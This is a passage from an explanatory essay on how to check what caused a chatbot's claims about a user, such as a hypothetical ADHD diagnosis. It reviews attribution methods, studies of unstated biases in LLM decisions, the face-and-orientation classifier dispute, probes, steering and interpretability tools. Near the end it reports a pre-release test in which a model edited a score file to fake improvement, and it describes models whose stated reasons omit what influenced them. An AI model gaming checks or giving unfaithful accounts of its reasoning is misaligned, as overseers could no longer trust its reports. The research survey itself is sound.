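A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested whether the scores predicted if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and some other methods that examine only the neighbourhood of the input did much better on some of the table datasets, but no better than chance on images. None of the datasets consisted of text.

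The methods also disagree with one another. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an example by Mukund Sundararajan and Amir Najmi in which SHAP and integrated gradients give different scores and it isn't clear which are correct. In the Bilodeau team's own experiments, the results of integrated gradients changed with the baseline, and nobody could have known the right baseline in advance. For Hannah, the baseline might be an empty memory or a typical user's memory. If most users miss deadlines too, a note about a missed deadline could score high against an empty memory and low against a typical one.

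In defence of these methods, a Shapley value correctly does what it was designed to do, which is to divide a difference among the things that produced it. The theorem also allows that methods can succeed when more is known about the model. For example, all the usual methods correctly describe a model that just adds up its features with fixed weights.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail, even for very simple functions, if a group of features is correlated, meaning that they tend to occur together. It also proves that scores for whole groups can avoid this problem. The May and June notes would then count as one feature, "missed deadlines", and nobody would have to divide the credit between them.

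Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. They calculate that for ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, about 20,000 runs would detect, without false alarms, more than 90 percent of cases in which a 5 percent change in the features shifts the output by more than 1 percent. This assumes that the output can't change too abruptly. The approach is the same as in Hannah's case, but with far more than 40 runs. A chatbot that answers partly at random would need even more.

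### Influences missing from the stated reasons

Repeated runs can also reveal influences that a model doesn't mention. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) built a system that searches for these influences automatically. They tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The models reasoned in writing before accepting or rejecting each applicant.

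A language model read 30 inputs from each collection and suggested attributes that might affect the decisions, such as the applicant's religion or how formally the application was written. For each attribute, software produced two versions of the same application, one that emphasised the attribute and one that removed or reversed it. The tested model made a decision on each version. Another language model then read the tested model's reasoning and judged whether it cited the attribute as a reason.

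The analysis relies on pairs in which the two decisions differ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they differ in 350 of 2,500 pairs. If religion has no effect, the differences are random and should split about evenly, with about 175 each way. A split of 221 to 129 would be very unlikely by chance. The net effect would be 92 applications out of 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points.

Given applications with the same finances, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. In pairs of applications where the decision changed, only 12.4 percent of its responses cited religion. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one application and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

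Arcuschin and colleagues counted an influence as unmentioned if at most 30 percent of the responses in such pairs cited it. On job applications, five of the seven models favoured women without mentioning it, and five favoured applicants with names or affiliations associated with Black people. These effects were mostly between 3 and 5 points. Across all three tasks, every unmentioned effect of gender favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. Some models also favoured loan applicants who wrote formally or seemed proficient in English. The researchers use "bias" for any systematic influence and leave others to judge whether a particular one is unfair.

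Grok 4.1 Fast had the fewest unmentioned influences because its reasoning often included demographics. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5 percent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But on loan applications it often called such details irrelevant, and the researchers' definition counts a dismissal as a mention. A model can therefore score well on this measure while calling a detail irrelevant that in fact influenced its decision.

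To test the system, the researchers instructed a Gemma model to favour or penalise certain attributes, either secretly or openly. The system found 85 percent of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. It can only find influences that the first language model suggests, and its strict statistical tests probably miss some small effects.

These results are averages over many applicants. In the invented split, most of the 350 changed decisions would be random, so a rejected applicant couldn't conclude that religion had decided the case. Hannah has the opposite problem because she has only one conversation to test. Forty runs can reveal only large influences. If a note changed the probability of her diagnosis by 3.7 percentage points, and the diagnosis appeared about half the time, she would need about 1,400 runs with the note and 1,400 without it just to make the margin of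 error as small as the effect.

### Changing only one thing

A test of this kind works only if the two versions differ in nothing else that matters, which is hard to achieve with text. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to check the altered applications, and it rejected 42 percent of the suggested attributes because their variations also changed something else. The variations that passed weren't perfect either. One loan applicant was called Miguel Garcia and belonged to a Hindu community, which is possible but unusual, and a model may react to the odd combination rather than to the religion.

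The amount of text that has to change also depends on the task. Kalyvas and colleagues found that models could often reverse their verdict on a film review by swapping a few emotional words. To reverse a judgment about whether one sentence follows from another, they often had to change people, actions or relationships. Rewriting Hannah's history so that her trouble with deadlines began this year instead of in childhood would mean changing many notes, and each change could itself affect the answer.

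Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that even adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model perform worse, and they want researchers to measure this sensitivity to trivial changes separately. Hannah's company could do so by deleting an unrelated note of about the same length, perhaps one about her favourite pasta, in another set of runs. If the diagnosis appears less often without the March note but not without the pasta note, the content of the March note is the likely reason.

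Arcuschin and colleagues partly answer these worries. They argue that an accidental feature of one altered application is unlikely to push thousands of different applications in the same direction. They also found similar effects across tasks and across models from different companies. They concede that some confounding may remain, for example if names associated with women are more common in certain occupations in the data. Their argument also depends on having many different inputs, which a single user doesn't have.

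### The dispute over faces and sexual orientation

The best-known dispute about what an identity claim was based on concerns photographs. For *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans at Detecting Sexual Orientation from Facial Images* (2018), Wang and Kosinski ran more than 35,000 pictures from a dating website through an existing face recognition network, which turns each face into a list of numbers. They then trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the person was gay or straight.

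When the classifier compared one gay and one straight man, it identified the gay man 81 percent of the time; the figure for women was 71 percent. With five photographs per person, the figures rose to 91 and 83 percent. Human judges scored 61 percent for men and 54 percent for women. Guessing would give 50 percent.

These percentages are easy to misread. In *Author Note*, a collection of replies to critics, Kosinski and Wang imagine 1,000 men, 70 of whom are gay. If a classifier with a score of 91 percent ranked the men by how likely they were to be gay, 47 of the top 100 would be gay. That is far more than the 7 expected from a random choice, but the claim "you are gay" would still be wrong for 53 of those 100 men.

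The dispute was mainly about what the classifier had detected. Wang and Kosinski reported that, in their pictures, gay men tended to have narrower jaws and longer noses than straight men, and lesbians larger jaws than straight women. They linked this to a theory that hormones before birth influence both sexual orientation and face shape.

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed a more ordinary explanation. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians, gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people, and young straight men were more likely to have beards. For pairs of women, guessing that the one with eyeshadow was straight was right 63 percent of the time. Adding six more questions, about things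 like hair length and lipstick, raised this to 70 percent, almost the same as the classifier's 71. The essay gives no such figure for men, for whom the classifier had done better.

They also argued that camera angle could explain the differences in jaws and noses. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and they suspected that straight men tend to photograph themselves from below and straight women from above.

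Kosinski and Wang accept that gay and straight people differ in grooming, but they argue that face shape matters too. They chose a network trained to recognise the same person in different pictures, which should make it less sensitive to things like glasses and lighting. Accuracy from the outline of the face alone was over 70 percent for men and over 60 percent for women. They add that the threat to privacy remains even if grooming explains the whole result, because people make many grooming choices unconsciously.

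Leuner's master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, *A Replication Study* (2019), repeated Kosinski and Wang's work with 20,910 pictures from dating websites in many countries. With one picture per person, the main classifier scored 68 percent for men and 77 percent for women, so the prediction worked again, but this time better for women. The outline of the face, which Kosinski and Wang had relied on, was among the least informative parts.

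Leuner then reduced each picture to a grid of five by five coloured squares and trained a new classifier on these. It still scored 63 percent for men and 72 percent for women. The squares contain almost no information about the shape of a nose or jaw, so some of the predictive information must be in the picture's colour and brightness. This might come from makeup, lighting, the type of phone or how a website compresses images. But because Leuner trained a new classifier, the result shows only that such information is enough to make a prediction. The original classifier may have relied on something else.

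Other tests by Leuner count against the simplest version of the grooming explanation. The score hardly changed when the groups contained equal shares of men with and without facial hair, or when they were balanced for glasses. Head angle was only weakly related to sexual orientation, but Leuner had already left out strongly angled pictures, which would hide part of any effect. Leuner also tested each factor separately, so several small differences in grooming could still add up.

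Leuner also changed the input to trained classifiers, as Hannah would with her chatbot. The critics had photographed themselves in both a stereotypically gay style and a stereotypically straight one, varying the angle, glasses, facial hair and makeup. Three classifiers gave the same label to both pictures of each person. But there were only three people, and a label can stay the same while the probability behind it changes a lot.

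Kosinski and Wang count Leuner's thesis and a later paper from 2022 as successful replications. Leuner's results replicate the prediction, but they don't show how much of it depends on face shape and how much on grooming, presentation and lifestyle. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (2018), Gelman, Mattson and Simpson object that the whole approach takes a social phenomenon out of its context in the name of precision.

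Pictures taken with the same lighting and angle, and without makeup or glasses, would be better evidence. The two sides disagree even about what earlier studies of this kind found. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite several in which human judges did no better than chance once the pictures were standardised. Kosinski and Wang report that people judged the dating pictures no more accurately than people in past studies had judged standardised ones, and conclude that the dating pictures weren't especially revealing. Both arguments rely on human judges, who may miss things that a classifier can detect.

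## Reading the model's internals

The company could also look for the source of Hannah's diagnosis in the model's internal activity. Researchers use the term "user model" for a model's internal representation of the person it is talking to. They have read attributes like age, gender and nationality from these representations, and have changed the representations to see how the answers change. Newer tools describe internal activity in words.

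### Training a probe

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's internal activity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built probes for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They used LLaMa2Chat-13B, a Meta chatbot model with public weights.

The researchers first needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. No suitable collection was available, so they had two language models invent 13,900 conversations, telling them, for example, that the user was male and that the conversation should reflect this. GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the text. Its guess matched the intended attribute in 88 percent of conversations for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status. It usually couldn't determine a user's education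 unless the conversation stated it.

The researchers ran each conversation through LLaMa2Chat, added the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or the age, and so on), and recorded one layer's activity at the last word. This gave them a list of 5,120 numbers, h. A probe turns such a list into a probability:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and w·h is the sum of those numbers after each is multiplied by its weight. The constant b shifts the total (Chen and colleagues leave it out), and σ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for conversations with, say, female users and low for the others.

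Suppose a layer had only three numbers, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and training produced w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = −0.1. Then w·h = 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. Adding b gives 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the probe gives a probability of about 73 percent that the user is female.

Chen and colleagues tested the probes on the fifth of the conversations they had kept out of training. The best probes were right 98 percent of the time for age, 97 percent for socioeconomic status, 96 percent for education and 94 percent for gender. Accuracy generally rose in later layers, which suggests that the probes weren't just detecting words in the text.

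These figures probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the invented users were supposed to display their attributes and real people often don't. The added sentence may also have prompted the model to compute a guess it would not otherwise have made. Faults in the training examples also carry over to the probe. The researchers had planned to include non-binary users, but dropped the category after finding that the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. A probe for ADHD trained on invented conversations might likewise learn to detect a stereotype of ADHD.

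### Changing the activity

Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the model's activity. A probe could perhaps detect whether Hannah uses British or American spelling, but her spelling may have had no effect on the diagnosis. To show that a representation influences the answers, researchers have to change it and see whether the answers change too.

They do this by steering, which means adding a multiple of w to the activity while the model writes its answer. Concept injection, the test of models' reports about themselves, works the same way. In the example with three numbers, adding 2 × w to h gives (3.6, −0.4, −0.3), and the probe's reading rises from 73 to 94 percent. The arithmetic guarantees that the reading will rise, but the experiment is needed to find out whether the model's answers will change.

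For each attribute, Chen and colleagues wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question while steering the model in opposite directions, for example towards "female" and towards "male", and asked GPT-4 to tell which answer was which. Random guessing would have been right about half the time. When the steering used the probes described above, GPT-4 was right for 24 of the 30 questions about gender and 28 of the 30 about socioeconomic status.

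The researchers trained a second set of probes on the activity at the end of the user's message, without the added sentence. These probes were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes but better at steering the answers. GPT-4 now matched the answers correctly for 28 questions about gender, 29 about socioeconomic status, and all 30 about age and about education. The best pattern for reading an attribute may therefore not be the best one for changing the answers.

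Some of the effects would be hard for a user to notice. When the researchers asked about transport to Hawaii, the model's answer initially included both direct and connecting flights. After they steered the model towards low socioeconomic status, its answer was that there were no direct flights.

Steering shows that a pattern can influence answers, but it doesn't show that the pattern influenced a particular answer. Researchers may push the activity further than any real conversation would. They may also change several attributes at once, since Chen and colleagues only assumed that the model represents the four attributes independently. A better way to explain one answer would be to remove the pattern that was already there and rerun the conversation many times.

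Hannah's case is harder still because the assumption and the answer involve the same word. If a researcher suppresses a pattern that makes the model more likely to write "ADHD", the diagnosis might disappear even if the pattern only prepared the model to write the word and represented nothing about Hannah. A more informative test would be to ask a different question, such as "How should I plan my week?", and see whether suppressing the pattern changes the advice.

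### Showing users what the model assumes

Chen and colleagues built their probes into a chat window called TalkTuner. A dashboard next to the conversation showed the current reading for each of the four attributes, with a percentage. Users could steer the model by setting an attribute to 100 or 0 percent, and then get a new answer.

Nineteen people tried it while asking for advice on a trip, an exercise plan and an outfit for a friend's birthday party. After six turns of conversation, the readings of their age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, the readings were right 70.4 percent of the time for men and 58.6 percent for women. One woman said she felt "a little offended" at not being understood.

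A male participant who had said nothing about his gender kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard indicated that the model was treating him as a woman. The dashboard apparently reflected the model's assumption accurately, even though the assumption was wrong. Chen and colleagues saw cases like this several times.

Nearly half of the participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One man asked for a 10-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to low, and got a plan for 8 days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Another participant, a woman, also found the answers better with that setting, and said it made her sad that the settings didn't match her own profile.

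Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the model's guesses about them, and seven worried about privacy. Even so, participants rated their desire to see the user model at 6.11 out of 7 on average. They were mostly students and researchers with a background in science or technology, so other people might react differently.

### The user's attribute or the model's assumption

The case of the man who was offered dresses shows that a user's real attribute can differ from what the model assumes about the user. A probe could be trained to predict either one, but a probe trained on real attributes may correct the model's mistakes without revealing them.

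Suppose someone trained an ADHD probe on conversations with people whom a psychiatrist had or had not diagnosed with the condition. The probe might learn to recognise ADHD from features of a person's writing that the model represents but never uses in its answers. Its output for Hannah would then be a separate prediction of whether she has ADHD, and would not show what the chatbot had assumed about her.

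Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, compared their readings of the model's internals with what they call the model's revealed beliefs. They asked the model follow-up questions that it could answer well only by assuming something about the user. For example, if someone asks where to renew a driver's licence and the model names an office in Tokyo, it is treating that person as living in Japan. A second language model judged the assumptions about the user behind each answer.

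The researchers, at Transluce, also replaced the separate probes with a single decoder, which is a copy of the language model with extra training. The decoder receives the recorded activity in place of ordinary words, together with a question such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?", and answers in words. They trained decoders for the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The decoders could also answer questions about attributes that had not appeared in their training.

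One test used real conversations with people who had stated their gender in a survey. The smaller model's decoder named the person's gender correctly 61 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73 percent of the time, more often than a simple probe trained on people's real gender did. This is evidence that the decoder was reading the model's assumption, even when that assumption was wrong.

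The larger model's decoder named the person's gender correctly only 47 percent of the time. Asking the model directly produced the correct answer 26 or 6 percent of the time, depending on the form of the question. Choi and colleagues suspect that direct questions may become less reliable as models become more capable. These accuracy rates are all too low to trust a single reading about a user.

Revealed beliefs are also hard to measure, because the follow-up question can create the assumption it is meant to detect. When the researchers asked a Llama model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female. They found only two requests that worked for the real conversations, one for a Wikipedia information box about the user and one for an obituary. Both worked only for gender and only in the smaller model. For Hannah, someone would need a question that draws out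 an assumption about ADHD without suggesting it. The question about planning her week might work, if the model reliably gives different advice to people with and without ADHD.

### Tracing how an answer comes about

Probes and decoders read what a model represents at one point in its computation, while circuit tracing tries to follow the steps from input to output. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes breaking a model's activity into features, which are patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, and working out how those features influence each other.

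When researchers asked a model for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, features for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". The researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model had therefore used the state as an intermediate step, although Texas did not appear in the question.

The result most relevant to Hannah concerns how the model added 36 and 59. The researchers traced the calculation and found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit, which is 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. Only one number in the low to middle nineties ends in 5, so combining the paths gives 95.

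The researchers then asked the model how it had reached the answer. It described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That explanation is a valid proof that 36 + 59 = 95, but it doesn't describe the computation the researchers found. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

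The chatbot may have learned to justify diagnoses in a similar way, from texts in which doctors and patients explain them. If so, it would cite missed deadlines and lost time no matter how it arrived at "ADHD". The arithmetic example shows that a correct answer and a sound explanation can come from different processes, but it doesn't prove that this happened with the chatbot's diagnosis.

A circuit found in one model may not exist in another. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that uses circular representations of numbers, somewhat like positions on a clock face. Tracing how an open model adds numbers or diagnoses people therefore provides weak evidence about Hannah's chatbot.

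Even a single model may handle closely related questions separately. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports on experiments that Josh Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, discussed with MIT Technology Review. Claude used one mechanism to identify bananas as yellow and another, unconnected one to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. Batson compares a model that contradicts itself to a book that recommends pizza on one page and pasta on another, and it would be odd to ask which of them the book really prefers.

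If Hannah asks the chatbot "Do I really have ADHD?" and it says yes, she can't assume that the answer comes from the mechanism that produced the diagnosis. A researcher who finds no assumption about ADHD in one mechanism also can't conclude that the whole model contains none.

### Putting internal activity into words

Probes require someone to decide beforehand what to look for. A method that Anthropic published in July 2026, the Jacobian lens, instead produces a list of words for whatever is active. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how it works. For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activity would affect the model's later output, both immediately and further on in the text. They averaged these effects over a thousand texts, which gave them a fixed table of numbers, J. They apply it to the activity h at one point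 in a conversation:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J·h))

Multiplying h by J estimates what the activity would typically become by the last layer. The norm step rescales the result. W is the table the model uses at the end to give every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The researchers then read the words with the largest shares. The averaging picks out words that an activity pattern tends to lead to across many texts, rather than in one particular sentence.

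The lists often contain words that appear in neither the input nor the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions taking a dangerous dose of medication, apparently unaware of the danger. "WARNING" and "dangerous" appeared in the list while the model was still processing the message.

The researchers also tested whether these patterns affect the model's answers. They asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and "spider" appeared in the list. When they replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another test, they asked about the capital, language, continent and currency of France, and replaced "France" with "China" in the model's activity. All four answers changed to the ones for China. The model therefore shares some information between tasks, which limits how far Batson's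 comparison with a book applies.

But the lens doesn't capture everything a model uses. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the same way. When asked, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. If someone removed "ADHD" from the patterns the lens detects, the chatbot might similarly stop naming the condition but keep writing to Hannah as if she had it.

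According to Anthropic, these patterns cover only a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. The lens identifies only single-token concepts, though the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Even if "ADHD" isn't in the list, the model may be using a related assumption.

Others have begun to check the method. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights in a commentary Anthropic invited. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

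### Checking the words

A decoder's answer is text generated by another language model, so it can be fluent and wrong for the same reasons as the chatbot's own explanation, even though it looks like direct access to the model.

Choi and colleagues found a case where a decoder's accurate readings were not a reliable guide to the model's behaviour. They built one decoder that read the activity of every layer and another that read only a middle layer, and neither was clearly better at reading users' attributes. They then altered the activity until each decoder gave a different attribute, for example "male" instead of "female". With the decoder that read every layer, the model's answers mostly changed too. With the middle-layer decoder, the model's behaviour changed much less. Someone who saw only the middle-layer decoder's output would have thought that the model was now treating its user as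 having the new attribute.

As a further check, the researchers used a separate method to find small groups of units inside the model that influenced whether it treated a user as French, Indian or South Korean. They strengthened these units and compared changes in the model's answers with changes in the decoders' readings. The readings followed the answers reasonably well, although the researchers had never trained the decoders on such changes. This is better evidence than a plausible description, because the readings could have differed from the answers.

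The Jacobian lens produces lists of words, which a person has to interpret. In a pre-release test, a model was asked to improve a system's performance score, and Anthropic's researchers saw it edit the score file instead of improving the system. The lens's list included the word "realistic", which they took as a likely sign that the model intended the false numbers to look plausible. They may be right, but the word alone doesn't establish an intention.

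"ADHD" would be just as ambiguous. It could concern Hannah, her friend or the general topic of the conversation. In the last few layers, it could appear only because the model is about to write it. It could also result from a company instruction not to diagnose ADHD. When Anthropic's researchers told a model not to think about something, the concept was less active than when they told it to think about it, but much more active than when they hadn't mentioned it.

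### Who could examine Hannah's chatbot

All these methods need access to the model's internal activity, which Hannah doesn't have with a commercial chatbot. Anthropic has released code for the Jacobian lens, and the website Neuronpedia offers a demonstration on models with public weights. Hannah could enter her conversation there, but the results would describe a different model that hadn't received her chatbot's stored memory or hidden instructions.

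The company would have access but would still face practical limits. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that circuit tracing captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short and simple prompts, and that some of the mechanisms it showed might be artifacts of the tools. People needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. Hannah's chatbot had notes from a year of conversations, so tracing its answer would probably take much longer.

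Probes take much less computing power to run, but someone has to collect suitable examples for every attribute. A decoder can answer questions about many attributes, but it has to be retrained for each model. Choi and colleagues used eight high-end processors to train the one for their larger model. The company could afford that, but might have little reason to do it just to explain one answer to the user who asked about it.

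### Finding "this user has ADHD"

Suppose the company does examine its model, using a complete record of the text it received that evening. The Jacobian lens shows "ADHD" while the model is processing Hannah's question, well before it writes the diagnosis. A decoder outputs "this user has ADHD" when asked what the model assumes about her health. When the researchers suppress the ADHD pattern, the diagnosis appears in 6 of 20 runs instead of 16, and the model also stops giving her planning advice meant for people with ADHD.

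Together, these invented results would be strong evidence that the model assumed Hannah had ADHD and that this assumption contributed to the diagnosis, but they wouldn't show where the assumption came from. To find out, the researchers could delete the March note about her friend's medication and see whether the pattern weakens, then do the same with the notes about her deadlines.

They also wouldn't show that Hannah has ADHD. The dashboard that Chen and colleagues built apparently reported correctly that the model was treating a male participant as a woman. If a similar dashboard showed Hannah "ADHD: 95 percent", the number would measure how closely the model's activity matched the pattern for ADHD, and it could be the same if the model had mistaken her friend's prescription for hers.

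## Whether an identity claim is true

Even a complete account of what caused Hannah's diagnosis wouldn't show whether she has ADHD, which depends on her attention, her childhood and how she copes at work. The memory system might have mistaken her friend's prescription for hers, and she might still have ADHD. Rejecting the diagnosis merely because it came from that mistake would be what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. The chatbot might also have weighed every symptom she mentioned as carefully as a doctor would and still been wrong, because it didn't know that she has slept four hours a night since January.

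### When the cause discredits the claim

The origin of a claim does affect how strong it is as evidence. Suppose Hannah had written "I'm sure I have ADHD", and tests showed that the chatbot agrees with 90 percent of the people who write this, whether or not they have the condition. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability that the chatbot would say "ADHD" if she has it, divided by the probability that it would say so if she doesn't. Here it is 90/90, or 1, so the chatbot's agreement gives her no reason to be more or less confident that she has ADHD.

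The claim could still be true even though the chatbot only echoed Hannah. She may have had good reasons for her suspicion, such as a brother with a diagnosis, and she still has them. But she would be wrong to count them twice, once as her own and once as the chatbot's.

A model can also echo personality labels that people mention in their writing. PsyPost's *AI's personality reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds* reports on a model that apparently relied on such mentions rather than on subtle features of people's language. One of the datasets contained an unusual amount of personality jargon. If someone writes "typical INTJ, I know", using a Myers-Briggs type code, a model can answer "INTJ" without inferring anything about the writer. It would score well on such texts but might do badly with people who never mention their type.

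Learning what caused a claim can also make it more credible. If the company showed that the chatbot had relied on things that distinguish people with ADHD from people who are merely overworked, Hannah should take the diagnosis more seriously. But someone has to identify those things by comparing people who have ADHD with people who don't, because studying the chatbot can't reveal them.

An identity claim that echoes the user can still be true and well supported. If a user mentions that she is a lesbian and the chatbot later refers to her as one, the claim is about as well founded as it could be. The evidence for an echoed claim is the user's own word, which is stronger evidence for some identity claims than for others.

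### What could settle the claim

Some identity claims concern things that people can measure or look up. For the claim "Your family likely came from Sicily", birth and immigration records may show where Hannah's great-grandparents lived. A DNA test is less direct because it compares her DNA with that of reference groups, and companies that use different groups can give the same person different percentages. Still, neither the records nor her DNA depend on what Hannah or the chatbot believes.

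Personality traits are measurable in a weaker sense. Psychologists most often describe personality using the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They usually measure these with questionnaires, so "you are an introvert" can mean that Hannah would score low on extraversion. But that score would come from how she describes herself, and no instrument measures extraversion directly.

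A profession sets the criteria for a diagnosis. For ADHD, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, requires an adult to have at least five of nine symptoms of inattention, or five of nine symptoms of hyperactivity and impulsivity, for at least six months. Several symptoms must have been present before age 12, and several must occur in at least two settings, such as work and home. The symptoms must also interfere with the person's life and not be better explained by another mental disorder. A year of messages about late work can cover some of these criteria, but it can't show what Hannah was like at age 10, and it may not show what she is like at home.

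Professional criteria also change. The previous edition of the manual required some symptoms before the age of 7. Someone whose symptoms began at 9 would have failed that requirement but would meet the present one. So "Hannah has ADHD" is true or false relative to criteria that people chose for practical and scientific reasons. Once they have chosen the criteria, though, whether Hannah meets them is not up to her or the chatbot.

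There is no agreed test for whether Hannah is an old soul or lived before. A historian could check whether a baker of a certain name lived in Lyon in 1780, but finding him wouldn't show that Hannah used to be him. People who believe in soul types may find "old soul" meaningful, and Hannah may use it to describe a taste for solitude and old books. She can check whether she has that taste, but no further observation would settle whether she has an old soul.

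Many identity statements combine several kinds of claim. "You became an introvert because your childhood was hard" combines a claim about a trait, a claim about the past and a claim that the second caused the first. The causal claim would be difficult to test for any one person, but someone who confirms the other two might wrongly take it as confirmed too.

### The person's own authority

When a chatbot tells someone "you are probably bisexual" or "you are really a woman", many people would say that person has the last word on whether it is true. Philosophers call this first-person authority. On the traditional view, people have it because they usually know their own beliefs, desires and feelings better than anyone else does.

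In *Trans Identities and First-Person Authority*, Talia Mae Bettcher (2009) defends a different, ethical basis for first-person authority. She accepts that people can deceive themselves and that others sometimes know better. But in her view, someone who says "I'm angry" or "I want to leave" is speaking for themselves and taking responsibility for an attitude. Another person who insists on the opposite wrongly speaks for them, even if that person happens to be right. Bettcher extends this to gender by distinguishing a person's view of what they are from their sense of who they are, which involves their values, commitments and reasons for acting. She takes claims about gender to concern who someone is, so other people lack the standing to overrule them.

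On this view, it is wrong for a chatbot to tell a user what his orientation really is, even when it guesses correctly. The argument shows who may speak for the user, but it doesn't show that what he says is true.

Critics have objected on several grounds. Burkay Ozturk (2017), in *The Negotiative Theory of Gender Identity and the Limits of First-Person Authority*, argues that first-person authority has limits and that people partly negotiate gender identities with one another. Alex Byrne (2020), in *Are Women Adult Human Females?*, argues that they are, which would make being a woman a biological matter that no declaration could settle. Elizabeth Barnes (2022), in *Gender without Gender Identity*, argues that theories based on an inner sense of gender leave out people with severe cognitive disabilities, who may have no such sense to declare.

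Robin Dembroff's *What Is Sexual Orientation?* (2016) proposes that a person's sexual orientation consists in how they are disposed to behave sexually under ordinary conditions. People can be wrong about their own dispositions. Some people who come out at 40 say they were mistaken about their orientation at 20, and it would be strange to tell them that this is impossible.

These objections weaken the idea that a person's word guarantees the truth, but they don't give a chatbot a better source. Even Wang and Kosinski, whose classifier predicted sexual orientation from photographs, took their correct answers from what people had said on a dating website about the partners they were looking for. A system trained and tested on such statements can at best predict what people would say about themselves. If it disagrees with someone who has thought about the question for years, the system is usually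 more likely to be wrong.

### The same answer every time

If Hannah asked her question 20 times and got the diagnosis every time, that would show that the chatbot is reliable in the sense psychologists use, meaning that a measurement gives the same result when repeated. It wouldn't show that the measurement is valid, meaning that it captures what it is supposed to. A bathroom scale that always shows five kilograms too much is reliable, but stepping on it again wouldn't reveal the error.

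Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested whether language models meet even the first requirement. They used recordings and transcripts of 15 calls to a call centre, divided into 552 segments. Three models analysed every segment four times, producing 213 measures of things such as the caller's emotions, engagement and style of thinking. The researchers then calculated an intraclass correlation for each measure:

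ICC = (MS_B − MS_W) / (MS_B + (k − 1) × MS_W)

MS_B measures how much the scores vary between segments, MS_W measures how much they vary when the same model analyses the same segment again, and k is the number of runs. If MS_B is 13, MS_W is 1 and k is 4, the result is 12/16, or 0.75. The researchers classify this as good and require at least 0.90 for excellent.

Only 31 of the 213 measures had excellent consistency between runs in all three models. Averaging the four runs raised that number to 89. Averaging cancels out random variation, but not errors that a model makes every time. In the example, it raises the coefficient from 0.75 to 12/13, or 0.92. Only 9 of the 31 measures, and 19 of the 89, also had nearly the same values in every pair of models. For many of the others, two models could each be consistent and still disagree, in which case at least one was consistently wrong.

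These measures concern passing states rather than lasting traits, and 15 calls is a small sample. Krzemińska and colleagues didn't compare the scores with anything the callers reported, so, as they acknowledge, their study doesn't show whether the scores are valid.

### Personality from real interviews

*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) examined both properties. In interviews, 555 American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They also filled out a ten-item Big Five questionnaire in the same session, and 518 had complete scores. Three language models read the interviews and estimated each person's traits.

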